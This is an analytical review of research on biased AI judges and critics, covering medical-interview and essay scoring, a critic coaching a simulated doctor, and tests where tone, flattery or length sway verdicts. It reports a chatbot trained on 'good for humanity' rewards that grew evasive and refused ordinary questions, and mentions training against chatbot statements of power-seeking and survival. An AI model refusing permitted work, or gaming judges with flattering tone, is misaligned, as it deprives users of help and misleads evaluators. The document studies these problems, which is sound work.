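Some of the most favourable results come from very small samples. *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues, 2026) found that total marks from GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro correlated at about 0.9 with the average of five physicians, on only seven transcripts. It also describes the models as more reliable, with ICCs of 0.77 and 0.82 against 0.38 for the physicians, but the physicians' figure measures agreement among five people, while each model's measures its agreement with itself over five runs. A model that always added two marks for a friendly greeting would score very well on self-agreement.

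*Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) tested four older models on a 28-item interview scale and found similar accuracy across the different areas of communication, so empathy did not appear unusually easy or hard to mark. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, the doctor being examined was also a language model. The AI examiner agreed with clinicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.39 and 0.33), but it struggled in cases that called for stricter marking. This is some evidence of leniency towards weak performances, though it comes from only four scenarios.

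### Strictness and halo in essay scoring

Essays don't show how a clinician treats a patient, but researchers can have many AI judges mark thousands of them at little cost. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, and 11 of those models mark another 1,400 essays in English. He fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, so he could not choose them to suit the results.

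The judges differed most in strictness. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's average mark was 219 points higher than the strictest judge's. Yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Two judges could therefore correlate equally well with the human marks and still disagree about whether most of a class should pass.

Sunkavalli also examined whether the judges were too lenient with weak writing. On ENEM, they gave the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points more than the human mark, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Essays often fall in the bottom fifth partly because their human marker was unusually harsh, so almost any second mark would be higher. The English essays each had two independent human marks, which allowed a fairer test in which essays were sorted by one human's marks and the judges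 were compared with the other human. The judges were still relatively generous to weak essays in two of the four English sets, but the third showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. As with the Japanese examiners, leniency towards weak work depended on the task and the marking scheme.

The statistical model behind his measure of halo predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted sub-scores. If a judge scores many essays higher than predicted for both grammar and argument, and many others lower than predicted for both, the residuals for the two skills will be correlated. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of skills.

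The planned comparison suggested that AI judges showed more halo than trained human raters, although the two groups marked different essays, in different languages and on different scales. The AI judges' halo averaged .264 on the Portuguese essays. The trained raters' halo was between .00 and .07 on one set of English essays and .26 on another, which gave a pooled baseline of .148. Sunkavalli had required a difference of more than .10, and the observed difference was .116.

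He then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two humans. On the other, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. No judge showed more halo than the human with the higher value on either set.

Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether AI judges have less halo than people. His estimates of human halo ranged from .00 to .26 when he fitted the statistical model to the humans alone, but from .36 to .59 when he fitted it to humans and judges together, even though the human marks were the same. He acknowledges that he ran the second comparison after seeing the first, in response to a review, and might not have run it if the first had come out the other way. He thinks resolving the question requires someone to repeat the matched comparison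 with a plan registered in advance.

The jump in the human figures probably has to do with how the statistical model estimates quality from everyone's marks. When two humans supply all the marks, an opinion they share counts as the quality of the essay. When a panel of AI judges joins them, the estimate moves towards the judges' view. A human who thinks better of an essay than the judges do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which will look like halo. The measure cannot distinguish a rater who confuses the traits from one who has a different but reasonable opinion of the whole essay.

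### Separate calls as a remedy

The judges usually gave all their sub-scores in one response. When six of the cheaper judges gave them in separate calls for 125 of the Portuguese essays, the median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the best evidence here for a practical remedy, although Sunkavalli added the test after registering his plan. Separate calls plausibly help because, in a single response, a high mark for grammar is already in the judge's context when it scores the argument.

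Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make marks more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 judges compare pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Asking about each criterion separately made little difference on average to how well the judges matched human choices. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate calls made the match worse for all 12. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reached the same main conclusions with separate calls as with the whole rubric at once. A separate call hides the other sub-scores, but the judge still reads the whole essay or interview, so a kind phrase in the transcript could still influence how it marks the diagnosis.

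### Why agreement and halo can miss a preference for tone

An ICC measures how much two raters disagree but not why. Suppose that a physician's marks for medical content have a variance of 9 across a class, and that two AI examiners start from the same marks. One adds random errors with a variance of 4. The other instead raises the marks of warm students and lowers those of cold ones, by amounts that also have a variance of 4. If warmth is unrelated to medical skill, both examiners have an ICC with the physician of about 0.82. (The leftover variance is the average of 0 for the physician and 4 for the model, which is 2, and 9/(9 + 2) is 0.82.) Being one standard deviation warmer than average gains a student nothing with the first examiner but two marks every time with the second, so only the second would teach a class, or a model in training, to put effort into warmth.

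High agreement is also less reassuring if the human raters have the same weakness. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) gives an example from language learners' writing. GPT-4.1's single overall score correlated at 0.927 with the human marks for complexity, while its score for complexity specifically correlated at 0.848. Real links between the skills could explain this, but so could a halo effect in the human marks. In that case, a model that reported its general impression would look more accurate than one that assessed complexity as instructed.

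Adding a second AI judge won't necessarily expose a bias toward friendly answers, because both judges may share it and confirm each other's marks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters on all seven sets of graded criteria. In Nolan and Burke's study, ChatGPT and Gemini also agreed with each other (kappa of 0.72) more than with the physician on the assessment and plan, but with only 12 students the difference could be due to chance.

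Residual halo is more relevant to the question, because it would appear if a judge let warmth affect several medical sub-scores. But it would also appear if the judge gave higher marks to long answers or tidy summaries. Nor does the measure show the direction of the effect. It would be just as high if good medicine raised the marks for manner, as happened with the human examiners at Heidelberg. Sunkavalli's essays were not marked for warmth, so even a settled answer about their halo would not show how a judge responds to a kind doctor.

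Researchers could use the clinical data for a more direct check by subtracting the physician's mark for medical content from the model's for each student, then seeing whether the difference is larger for students with a warmer manner. None of the clinical studies above reports this comparison. Gao and colleagues have deposited their scores in a public archive, so someone could attempt it for the 92 students in Beijing. But the communication marks there would only weakly indicate who had been warm, because the faculty placed half of the class within a three-mark band and the scale also rewarded clinical reasoning.

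## A critic model coaching a simulated doctor

In a 2024 workshop paper, Redgate and colleagues used language models for every role in simulated clinical interviews, including a doctor and a critic that told the doctor how to improve. People who read the conversations found that giving the critic detailed guidelines improved how the doctor handled feelings, but not how it handled information. No other experiment tests so directly whether AI critics favor tone over substance. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from eight conversations, and the question meant to measure information gathering measured something else.

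### The coaching loop

Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all four roles. The patient model received a vignette, a short description of a case, and answered in at most 60 words per turn. The doctor model started with no information about the patient, had 50 words per turn and had to give a diagnosis. A moderator model stopped the conversation when it reached a natural end. The critic model then read the transcript and wrote up to 100 words of feedback. The researchers gave this feedback to the doctor model, added a scripted reply from the doctor saying it would use the feedback, and started a second conversation. They kept only the second conversation. The design partly follows the self-play used to train AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot.

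There were two vignettes. In one, a 19-year-old student has pale patches spreading on his hands and face. In the other, a 45-year-old woman has had painless rectal bleeding for two weeks. For each vignette the researchers ran the loop with four different constitutions for the critic:

- *Best Practices* sets out the framework for patient-centred communication in 52 short items under six headings.
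- *Empathetic* has three items, on expressing warmth, showing an understanding of feelings, and gently exploring feelings that the other person has not stated. It comes from a framework for online peer support, and its text still refers to a "peer supporter" and a "seeker's post".
- *Doctor* tells the critic that it is advising a doctor who has just spoken to a patient, and that it should give feedback as it sees fit.
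- *No Constitution* tells the critic only to give feedback as it sees fit.

The researchers recruited 215 people online to judge the results. Each person read two pairs of conversations side by side, which together covered all four constitutions. For each pair, they answered six questions about which doctor was better, one for each heading of the framework.

| Dimension | What the raters compared | Result |
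|---|---|---|
| Fostering the relationship | Open and honest communication | Best Practices preferred to the other three |
| Gathering information | Giving the patient the chance to ask all their health questions | No clear difference |
| Providing information | Explaining things so that the patient could understand | No clear difference |
| Decision making | Involving the patient in decisions as much as they wanted | Best Practices preferred to the other three |
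| Enabling treatment behaviour | Making sure the patient understood how to take care of their health | Best Practices worse than Doctor and No Constitution |
| Responding to emotions | Giving attention to the patient's feelings | Best Practices preferred to the other three; Empathetic also did well |

The critic's detailed guidelines produced a doctor who seemed kinder, but when the raters picked an overall favourite from each pair, no constitution clearly came out ahead. Many raters disliked wordy or overly emotive replies, even ones they had rated as more empathetic.

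### Why feelings might be easier to coach

Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate concern by adding sensitive-sounding phrases, whereas exchanging information takes planning and a sense of what the other person knows. They think this makes practical skills harder for language models both to judge and to learn. A better critic would help if the problem is that the current one can't judge an interview's content, but not if the simulated doctor can't act on good advice.

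The text of Best Practices gives some support to the idea that something went wrong between the critic's instructions and the doctor's behaviour. Of its 52 items, 28 concern gathering information, providing it or helping the patient to follow treatment, and only five concern responding to emotions, so the instructions did not favour feelings. But the critic had only 100 words to cover them all and had to choose which to mention. Those choices would be the best available evidence on whether AI critics attend more to tone, but Redgate and colleagues report no analysis of what the critics wrote. The critic may have commented mainly on warmth, or it may have given sound advice on history taking that the doctor ignored.

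The doctor's 50-word limit could also have produced the result without any failure of judgment, since a sentence of sympathy uses ten or fifteen of those words. This might explain why Best Practices did worse on making sure patients knew how to look after themselves. If so, it would be a small example of competence falling as tone improves, but the limit would be part of the cause, and a doctor with 200 words per turn might offer both sympathy and self-care advice.

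The division into emotional and practical skills is debatable. Redgate and colleagues count decision making as emotional without giving a reason, but the constitution's list for that skill includes outlining the choices, reaching agreement, and planning for unexpected outcomes, which are all practical. If decision making counts as practical, the detailed constitution improved both of the emotional skills and one of the four practical ones. That result still leans towards tone, but less clearly.

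### Measuring the wrong kind of question

The table's second row is the weakest part of the study, because a doctor gathers information by asking questions, but the raters judged whether the *patient* could ask them. Redgate and colleagues adapted their questions partly from *Patient-Centered Communication (PCC) scale* (Moser, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which validated a seven-item measure from a US national health survey. *The association between electronic health information usage and patient-centered communication* lists the seven items, and five of the experiment's six questions are nearly identical to them. The questions are sensible for people rating their own care but less suitable for strangers reading a transcript, who cannot know how much the simulated patient wanted to be involved in decisions.

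The researchers reproduce two conversations from the rating screen that show the problem. Both doctors are talking to the student with pale patches, and both suggest vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. One says that it understands his concern and that the change can be worrying, then asks whether he has any other symptoms. The student says no, and asks whether this is typical and whether the patches will spread. The other doctor says it could also be a fungal infection, then asks about itching, scaling and his family. The student answers each question and asks none about his illness. The second doctor took the better history, but a rater following the wording of the rating question could reasonably choose the first.

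Both doctors then told the student to see a dermatologist, although their instructions said not to send the patient to a healthcare provider. None of the six questions would have revealed this. No one scored the diagnoses either, although the researchers had the correct resolution of each case, which they mention leaving out of the paper.

The second conversation may also have been a poor test of history taking. The prompts suggest that the doctor still had the first conversation in its context when it met the same patient again, so it would have had little reason to ask for information it already had.

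### Eight conversations and 215 readers

The number of raters makes the study look larger than it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that conversations produced under the same constitution vary in quality with a variance of 1, and that readers' opinions of any one conversation also have a variance of 1. Each constitution had two conversations and about 215 readings, so the variance of its average is

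1/2 + 1/215 = 0.505

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.71. Counting only the disagreement among raters would give 0.07. Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. The raters can therefore establish that these conversations differed, but not that the constitutions would produce the same difference again. Spreading the same raters over a hundred conversations would have been a much stronger test, and a cheap one, because the model calls cost $60, while the raters' fees came to about £590.

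The confidence intervals are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Four constitutions form six pairs, which gives 36 comparisons across the six dimensions. At the 95% level, about two of these would look like real differences even if there were none. The three wins for Best Practices involve nine comparisons, too many to explain this way, but its loss on treatment behaviour involves only two and could be due to chance.

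The raters were probably responding to something in the text, not just to a general liking for one doctor. They answered all six questions about a pair on the same screen, where a halo effect would push the answers in the same direction. But the conversations they preferred for attention to feelings did worse on practical instructions.

The study lacks the most important comparison, which is with the doctor's conversations from before the feedback. Redgate and colleagues had those conversations and could have shown them to the raters too. Their baseline was a critic without guidelines, which still gave feedback. If all four critics had greatly improved the doctor's history taking, the results could have looked the same. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI feedback improves practical skill, only that these guidelines did not visibly improve it beyond what the critic without guidelines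 achieved.

The critics also did not score anything, so the experiment does not test whether a critic gives warm answers higher marks. The researchers argue that a constitution affects training mainly through this kind of coaching, and that better conversations should lead to better trained models. That fits the half of Constitutional AI that trains on revised answers. In the other half, the critic only chooses between finished answers, and a model that is poor at explaining how to take a patient's history could still recognise the better of two answers.

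### Specific and general principles

The idea for the Doctor constitution came from Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They asked whether a critic needs detailed rules or can work from one broad aim. They targeted chatbot statements that express a desire for power, survival or self-replication, a taste for risk, or an insistence on the chatbot's own identity. They wrote four specific principles for each of these five traits, and a general version with nine variations on doing what is best for humanity, such as asking which answer someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. As in Constitutional AI, they trained reward models on a feedback model's choices. Two of the reward models were trained on the same questions and answers, so only the constitution differed.

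The general principles worked nearly as well on several traits. They did worst on insistence on a separate identity, where the reward models preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait is less obviously connected to human welfare. They also seemed to work only in the largest reward model, with 175 billion parameters. Specific principles still gave finer control. Under the general approach, the model decides for itself what is good for humanity based on whatever its training data contained, which Kundu and colleagues saw as a potentially huge problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before anyone uses the system.

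One of the chatbots that the researchers trained against these reward models did lose competence. Its reward model had learned only from the good-for-humanity comparisons, with no human judgments of helpfulness. The chatbot was reasonably competent for the first 250 training steps and then grew evasive. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, a typical version replied that it was not designed for such questions, recommended human experts, and offered to help with another topic. An automated measure of harmfulness rated this chatbot the safest of the three compared, but human judges, told to penalise evasiveness, marked it down. Adding human comparisons for helpfulness to the reward model's training data prevented the decline. The original reward had contained no measure of usefulness, and although the replies remained courteous throughout, nothing suggests that a preference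 for courtesy caused the evasiveness.

Redgate and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with this work, but the two studies barely overlap. They present the Doctor constitution as asking for what a good doctor would do, yet its text never mentions a good doctor or any other standard. It adds to the empty constitution only the statement that the feedback is for a doctor, which the critic could see from the transcript. Unsurprisingly, the raters could not tell the two apart on any dimension, and this result is not evidence about general principles. The success of Best Practices is also hard to attribute to detail, because that constitution was longer than the others, covered more subjects, and used the same six headings as the raters' questions. Its critic was in effect given the rating criteria in advance. It had the same advantage on the practical dimensions, which makes the lack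 of improvement there more telling.

### Related tests since 2024

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with more conversations or a proper control. *C3AI* (2025) reports that no one had yet investigated even the simpler question of whether a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. Three later studies fill some of the gaps.

In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to answer questions about mental health. They used four vague principles for one copy and four specific ones for the other, and left a third copy without fine-tuning. Evaluators scored answers to 100 queries on five guidelines worth up to ten points each. The copy without fine-tuning averaged 13.74 out of 50, the copy trained on vague principles averaged 18.29, and the copy trained on specific ones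 averaged 24.08.

These gains were practical. Scores for providing crisis resources rose from 1.13 without training to 1.58 with vague principles and 2.91 with specific ones. But the specific principle named the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and a model can learn to add a phone number as easily as a sympathetic phrase, so the result may be only weak evidence against the idea that AI feedback mainly improves tone. It may be more useful to distinguish things a model can add to any answer, such as a crisis line or a kind word, from things that depend on what the other person has just said, such as a good follow-up question. Lyu and colleagues did not score tone separately and give no measure of uncertainty, so their study can't show whether tone or practical help improved more.

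The other two studies tested people. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* reports a randomised trial completed by 95 medical students. Half practised on an AI patient while an AI tutor offered hints, and the others read the same cases in stages. All then interviewed a new AI patient. The coached students averaged 3.53 out of 5 for communication, against 2.64 for the others, and the share who expressed empathy was 31 percentage points higher. They were no better at diagnosis, with 84% correct against 86%. This is close to the pattern in Redgate's experiment, although the coached students were also more likely to ask about drug allergies.

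The tutor may not be the reason the coached students improved. Their gains were in conversation, which the comparison group had not practiced at all. The tutor sent 115 messages across the 118 learning sessions recorded on the platform, or about one per session, so most of the benefit could have come from talking to the simulated patient. The examination scores also came from an AI evaluator. If it gave too much credit for sympathetic phrases, the gain in communication would be inflated.

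*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (Borg, Schiött and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in Stockholm. In the study, 115 medical students interviewed robotic patients in pairs or small groups. After each of five cases, 61 students received about a page of AI feedback and the other 54 received none. Each student then interviewed a person acting as a patient, and a consultant who did not know the student's group gave a mark out of ten. Students with feedback averaged 7.39 and the others 6.68. General history taking accounted for 0.43 of the 0.70-point gain and was the only area with a statistically significant improvement. Neither of the two communication scores changed reliably.

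The researchers assigned students to feedback by hospital and week, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the study compared students who received feedback with students who did not, which Redgate's experiment didn't do, and human experts' scores showed that a practical skill improved. The feedback focused on history taking and used a format that Borg and colleagues had checked against specialists' assessments. This suggests a simpler explanation of which skills improve, which is that learners get better at what the feedback covers. The result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to think that AI critics may be able to teach people to gather information.

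### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive version would keep the coaching loop, but each vignette would contain facts that the patient reveals only when the doctor asks. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a doctor model with a simulated patient and an AI evaluator, already instructs its patient not to reveal all the key information at once. After the feedback, the doctor would see a new patient so that it could not rely on remembered answers.

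The comparison groups should include a simulated doctor who gets a second attempt without feedback. The others would receive feedback from critics with an emotional constitution, a practical one, or both, all of similar length. If the practical constitution improved history taking on its own but not when combined with the emotional one, the critic would be able to teach the skill but would be neglecting it in favour of tone. If the practical constitution failed even on its own, the researchers could have a physician write the comments. If history taking then improved, the fault would lie with the critic; otherwise, it would lie with the simulated doctor or the method.

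The researchers would measure competence by whether the diagnosis was right, how many of the hidden facts the doctor uncovered, and whether the advice was safe. Separate raters would judge warmth from the same transcripts. The researchers would also sort the critic's comments by subject and check whether the doctor acted on each one. They would run the test with and without the 50-word limit.

This would take far more than two conversations per constitution. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 70% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

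7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 290 conversations

with most of them on different cases. A program can check diagnoses and hidden facts against the vignette, so only the ratings of warmth would need human readers. Finally, the researchers would fine-tune a doctor model on the conversations from each group and test it on new patients without a critic, since a habit that does little harm in one coached interview could grow stronger over thousands of training examples.

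## Judges shown wrong answers and rude answers

The critics that coached the simulated doctor gave no scores. Researchers can test a critic's scoring directly by changing one thing about an answer, such as a fact or the tone, and measuring how much the score changes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) did this with judges that are now several generations old. Rudeness lowered an answer's score about seven times as much as a factual error did. This is weaker evidence that tone outweighs substance than the ratio suggests, because the rude answers differed from the originals far more than the wrong ones did.

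### The altered answers

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. A judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a baseline model, here an early GPT-4, and the model's score is roughly the share of comparisons it wins. The answers being tested came from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and its instructions listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

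| Version | What changed | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | The whole answer became as rude and jeering as possible | 96% |
| Concise | The answer shrank to its essentials | 63% |
| Wrong | One salient fact became false | 13% |
| Bland | The answer used as few different words as possible | 8% |

The researchers added the factual errors by hand. GPT-4o mini wrote the other three versions, with instructions to change only the style and keep the core meaning.

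Feuer and colleagues concluded that LLM judges penalize unconventional style heavily and major errors fairly lightly. The researchers consider sarcasm a minor fault in an assistant and a false statement a serious one, so they think the judge weighted these faults wrongly.

### One wrong line and 27 rude ones

The paper reprints one answer in all its versions. A user asks how to build a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. In the wrong version, one line tells the user to make sure that the data is *not* in a consistent format. The sarcastic version has a jibe in each of its 27 lines, such as "Pick your poison!", and loses some useful detail. For example, the original suggested particular language-processing libraries, but the sarcastic version only remarks that the options are endless.

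The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough way to allow for this difference in dose. If an answer wins a share p of its comparisons, its score relative to the baseline is

ln(p / (1 − p))

The same Llama model scored 40.8 elsewhere in the paper. If its unaltered answers won 40.8% of comparisons here too, the wrong answers won about 35.5% and the sarcastic ones about 1.6%. On that assumption, the error lowered the Bradley-Terry score by 0.23 and the sarcasm lowered it by 3.7. Spread over 27 lines, that is about 0.14 per sarcastic line, less than the drop from the single wrong line. The effects probably don't add up evenly, since the first insult may account for most of the drop. But the calculation shows that the ranking of the two faults depends on how much of each the researchers put in, and they had no common scale for setting those amounts.

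The judge's instructions also called for a "conversational and friendly" tone unless the user wanted something else, so a sarcastic answer broke a stated rule, just as a wrong answer did. The judge enforced the rule about tone much more strictly than the one about correctness, but it did not add the tone criterion itself.

The judge may have given some of the 96% penalty because the answers were unusual, not because of their tone. In a separate test with the same judge, Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers in two ways, expecting this to make the answers look more authoritative. Scores instead fell by 48% and 49%, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. References have no emotional tone, yet adding several lowered scores more than three times as much as a factual error did.

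None of the four versions was warmer than the original, so the experiment can't show whether warmth raises scores. A judge could penalize insults severely without rewarding compliments. The original answer opened with "What a fantastic idea!" and closed by wishing the user luck. The bland version kept the good wishes and changed the opening only to "What a great idea!", so its small drop in score doesn't measure the effect of removing warmth. The concise version dropped both phrases, but it also dropped much of the explanation.

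### Criteria that move together

The paper's other main result is about how much weight each criterion carried. Judges gave a verdict on each of the five criteria and an overall verdict, and Feuer and colleagues correlated the scores across models. They averaged the results for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
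|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The instructions didn't rank the criteria, so Feuer and colleagues describe the judges as implicitly reweighting them in favour of style and completeness. The judges were told to reward conciseness, but their overall scores barely reflected it, which is hard to explain without such reweighting. Reweighting also fits the 63% loss for shortened answers.

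The case for style over correctness is much weaker. Correctness also correlates highly with overall score, and each data point is a whole model, not a single answer. Even if a judge decided every comparison purely on correctness, average style scores would still correlate with overall scores if the models that made fewer mistakes also wrote better. The models ranged from GPT-4 versions down to OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, and a range that wide makes almost any two good qualities correlate. Style also covered more than tone. Its definition was mostly about varied vocabulary, creativity and avoiding formulaic lists, and mentioned friendliness only at the end.

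In an analysis of 12,000 single verdicts from GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one underlying factor, which the researchers called quality. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between GPT-4o's verdicts on correctness and on style. This overlap makes it hard to tell which of the two drove the overall verdict. Part of it may be a halo effect, despite instructions to the judge not to mix criteria.

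Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call this kind of halo effect "criteria entanglement". They edited pieces of creative writing to exploit it and counted how often the score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 34% of edited pieces gained that much, compared with 8% of unedited ones. With GPT-4o mini, the shares were 19% and 4%.

Entanglement was weaker in role-play, where the judges deducted points on each dimension separately. The share for DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 13% to 21%, and for GPT-4o mini it fell from 15% to 9%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the separate scoring, which fits Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls reduced halo in essay marks. A drawback of separate scoring was that, in a related test, judges flagged one or two problems on a dimension even when there were none. Because of entanglement, a friendly manner could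 raise the mark for accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not vary friendliness to test this.

Benchmarks with known answers give firmer evidence that this kind of judge can miss a loss of substance. Feuer and colleagues compared three Llama models before and after further training on a preference dataset. In the most striking case, the judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while the model's score on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two models also scored higher with the judge and lower on knowledge. Safety and instruction following improved in some cases, so the judge's preference for the later versions wasn't necessarily wrong. Feuer and colleagues attribute one such model's ranking above GPT-4 to its long and "blandly polite" answers, but they did not measure politeness separately.

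### Emotional and flattering answers

Two later benchmarks test emotional tone more directly. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) took 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with a better and a worse answer. They had a model rewrite one answer in an emotional tone without changing its correctness, then asked six judges to choose again. Between 20% and 35% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Repeating the comparison unaltered changed at most 3% of verdicts, and making an answer longer changed 2% to 12%.

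The judges mostly favored less emotional answers. They were less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse answer was. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest, but even cheerfulness didn't help. This counts against the idea that judges reward warmth in general, but it also shows that tone can override substance, since some good answers lost to worse ones because they sounded upset. The setting also matters, because emotion adds little to an arithmetic solution but is useful in a reply to a frightened patient. Ye and colleagues tested sentiment only on the first kind of question.

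Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, used more ordinary requests and looked for the opposite mistake. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A model then added emotion to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes, for four of the stronger judges, along with the figures for flattery, confident wording and length.

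| Judge | Emotion | Flattery or agreement | Confident wording | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 8.1% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 14.8% | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 13.0% |

The older GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 22% of its correct verdicts in response to emotional wording and 40% in response to flattery. Small models fine-tuned as judges changed between 21% and 51% in response to emotional wording. The stronger general models were fairly resistant to emotional wording, but flattery and length affected their verdicts more often.

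These figures don't contradict Ye and colleagues. The emotional answer in this test is always the one that should lose, so a judge biased against emotion would do very well. The figures may be too high, because some verdicts would have changed without any bias toward emotion. Across all twelve kinds of bias tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The figures may also be too low, because Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the better answer after the rewriting. This was meant to remove pairs whose quality had changed by accident, but it would also remove any pair in which emotion or flattery had led Gemini to choose the worse answer. They started with 500 pairs for each bias and ended with 397 for emotion and 295 for flattery.

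None of these experiments uses changes in tone and fact of comparable size, and none includes the GPT, Claude or Gemini models released in 2026. A fair comparison would add errors to an answer one at a time and count how many cancel the gain from rewriting it in a warm tone. Without that measurement, any claim about how much inaccuracy a pleasant tone offsets in a current judge's scores is a guess.

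### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

A judge may penalize an error only slightly because it detected the error but gave it little weight, or because it missed the error. Only the first reflects the judge's priorities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, though for natural differences between answers rather than planted ones. It asked 21 language models which of two answers was better overall for 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, it also asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as friendliness, detail or factual accuracy. The judges included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

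The attribute comparisons show what a judge perceives. To estimate its priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted weights that predict its overall choices from those comparisons:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d is 1 if answer A has more of an attribute, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the judge gave no clear verdict or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. In one version of the fit, the judge Gemma 3 27B had a weight of 0.29 for empathy. At that weight, showing more empathy would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 57%.

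The table gives the average size of the weights, scaled so that the average attribute has a weight of 1. It also shows how often two judges who had picked different winners agreed about an attribute, counting only cases in which both gave a consistent answer.

| Attribute | Average weight | Agreement between judges with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 66% |
| Empathy | 1.62 | 88% |
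| Warmth | 1.41 | 86% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 64% |
| Politeness | 0.82 | 85% |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 85% |
| Friendliness | 0.60 | 84% |
| Enthusiasm | 0.45 | 90% |

Correctness of the final answer had more than six times the weight of friendliness, which is fairly good evidence that tone did not matter more than substance to these judges on these pairs. However, when judges disagreed about the winner, they usually agreed on which answer was more enthusiastic but agreed on which was more accurate only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This suggests a different problem, which is that a judge can give accuracy a high priority and still fail to reward it if it can't tell which answer is accurate.

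The weights show size but not direction, so a large one could in principle be a penalty. Weight is also divided among related attributes. For example, a warmer answer is usually also friendlier and more polite. The five warm attributes in the table (all but assertiveness and the two measures of accuracy) have a combined weight of up to 4.9, more than final-answer correctness alone. But final-answer correctness, factual accuracy, correctness of the steps and logical validity have a combined weight of up to 7.3.

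The judges also differed in ways the averages don't show. Cao and colleagues gave 19 of them the same attribute comparisons, so that only their priorities could differ. Empathy was among the three largest positive weights for five of these judges. Gemma 3 27B weighted it above correctness, while the newer Gemma 4 31B gave the most weight to following instructions. Empathy may deserve a high weight where it comes up. The judges could consistently say which answer had more of it in only about 15% of cases, and it probably mattered in some of those conversations.

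The weights in the table come from the models' verdicts, not from people's. Cao and colleagues also checked which attributes went with the preferred answer in the original datasets, whose labels came from people, AI models and benchmark designers. The friendlier answer was the preferred one 64% of the time, and the figures for politeness, enthusiasm and assertiveness were between 63% and 65%. The answer with the more correct final result was preferred 79% of the time, and the more sycophantic answer 52% of the time, little better than chance. These are simple associations, so they partly reflect friendlier answers being better in other ways.

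Because the method separates a judge's comparisons on each attribute from the weight it gives that attribute, Cao and colleagues could keep the comparisons and fit new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, which removed about a sixth of the disagreements, and all 21 judges improved. In tests on four judges, reweighting with 256 labels per dataset worked better than fine-tuning the model on the same labels, although fine-tuning on all the available labels did better for three of the four.

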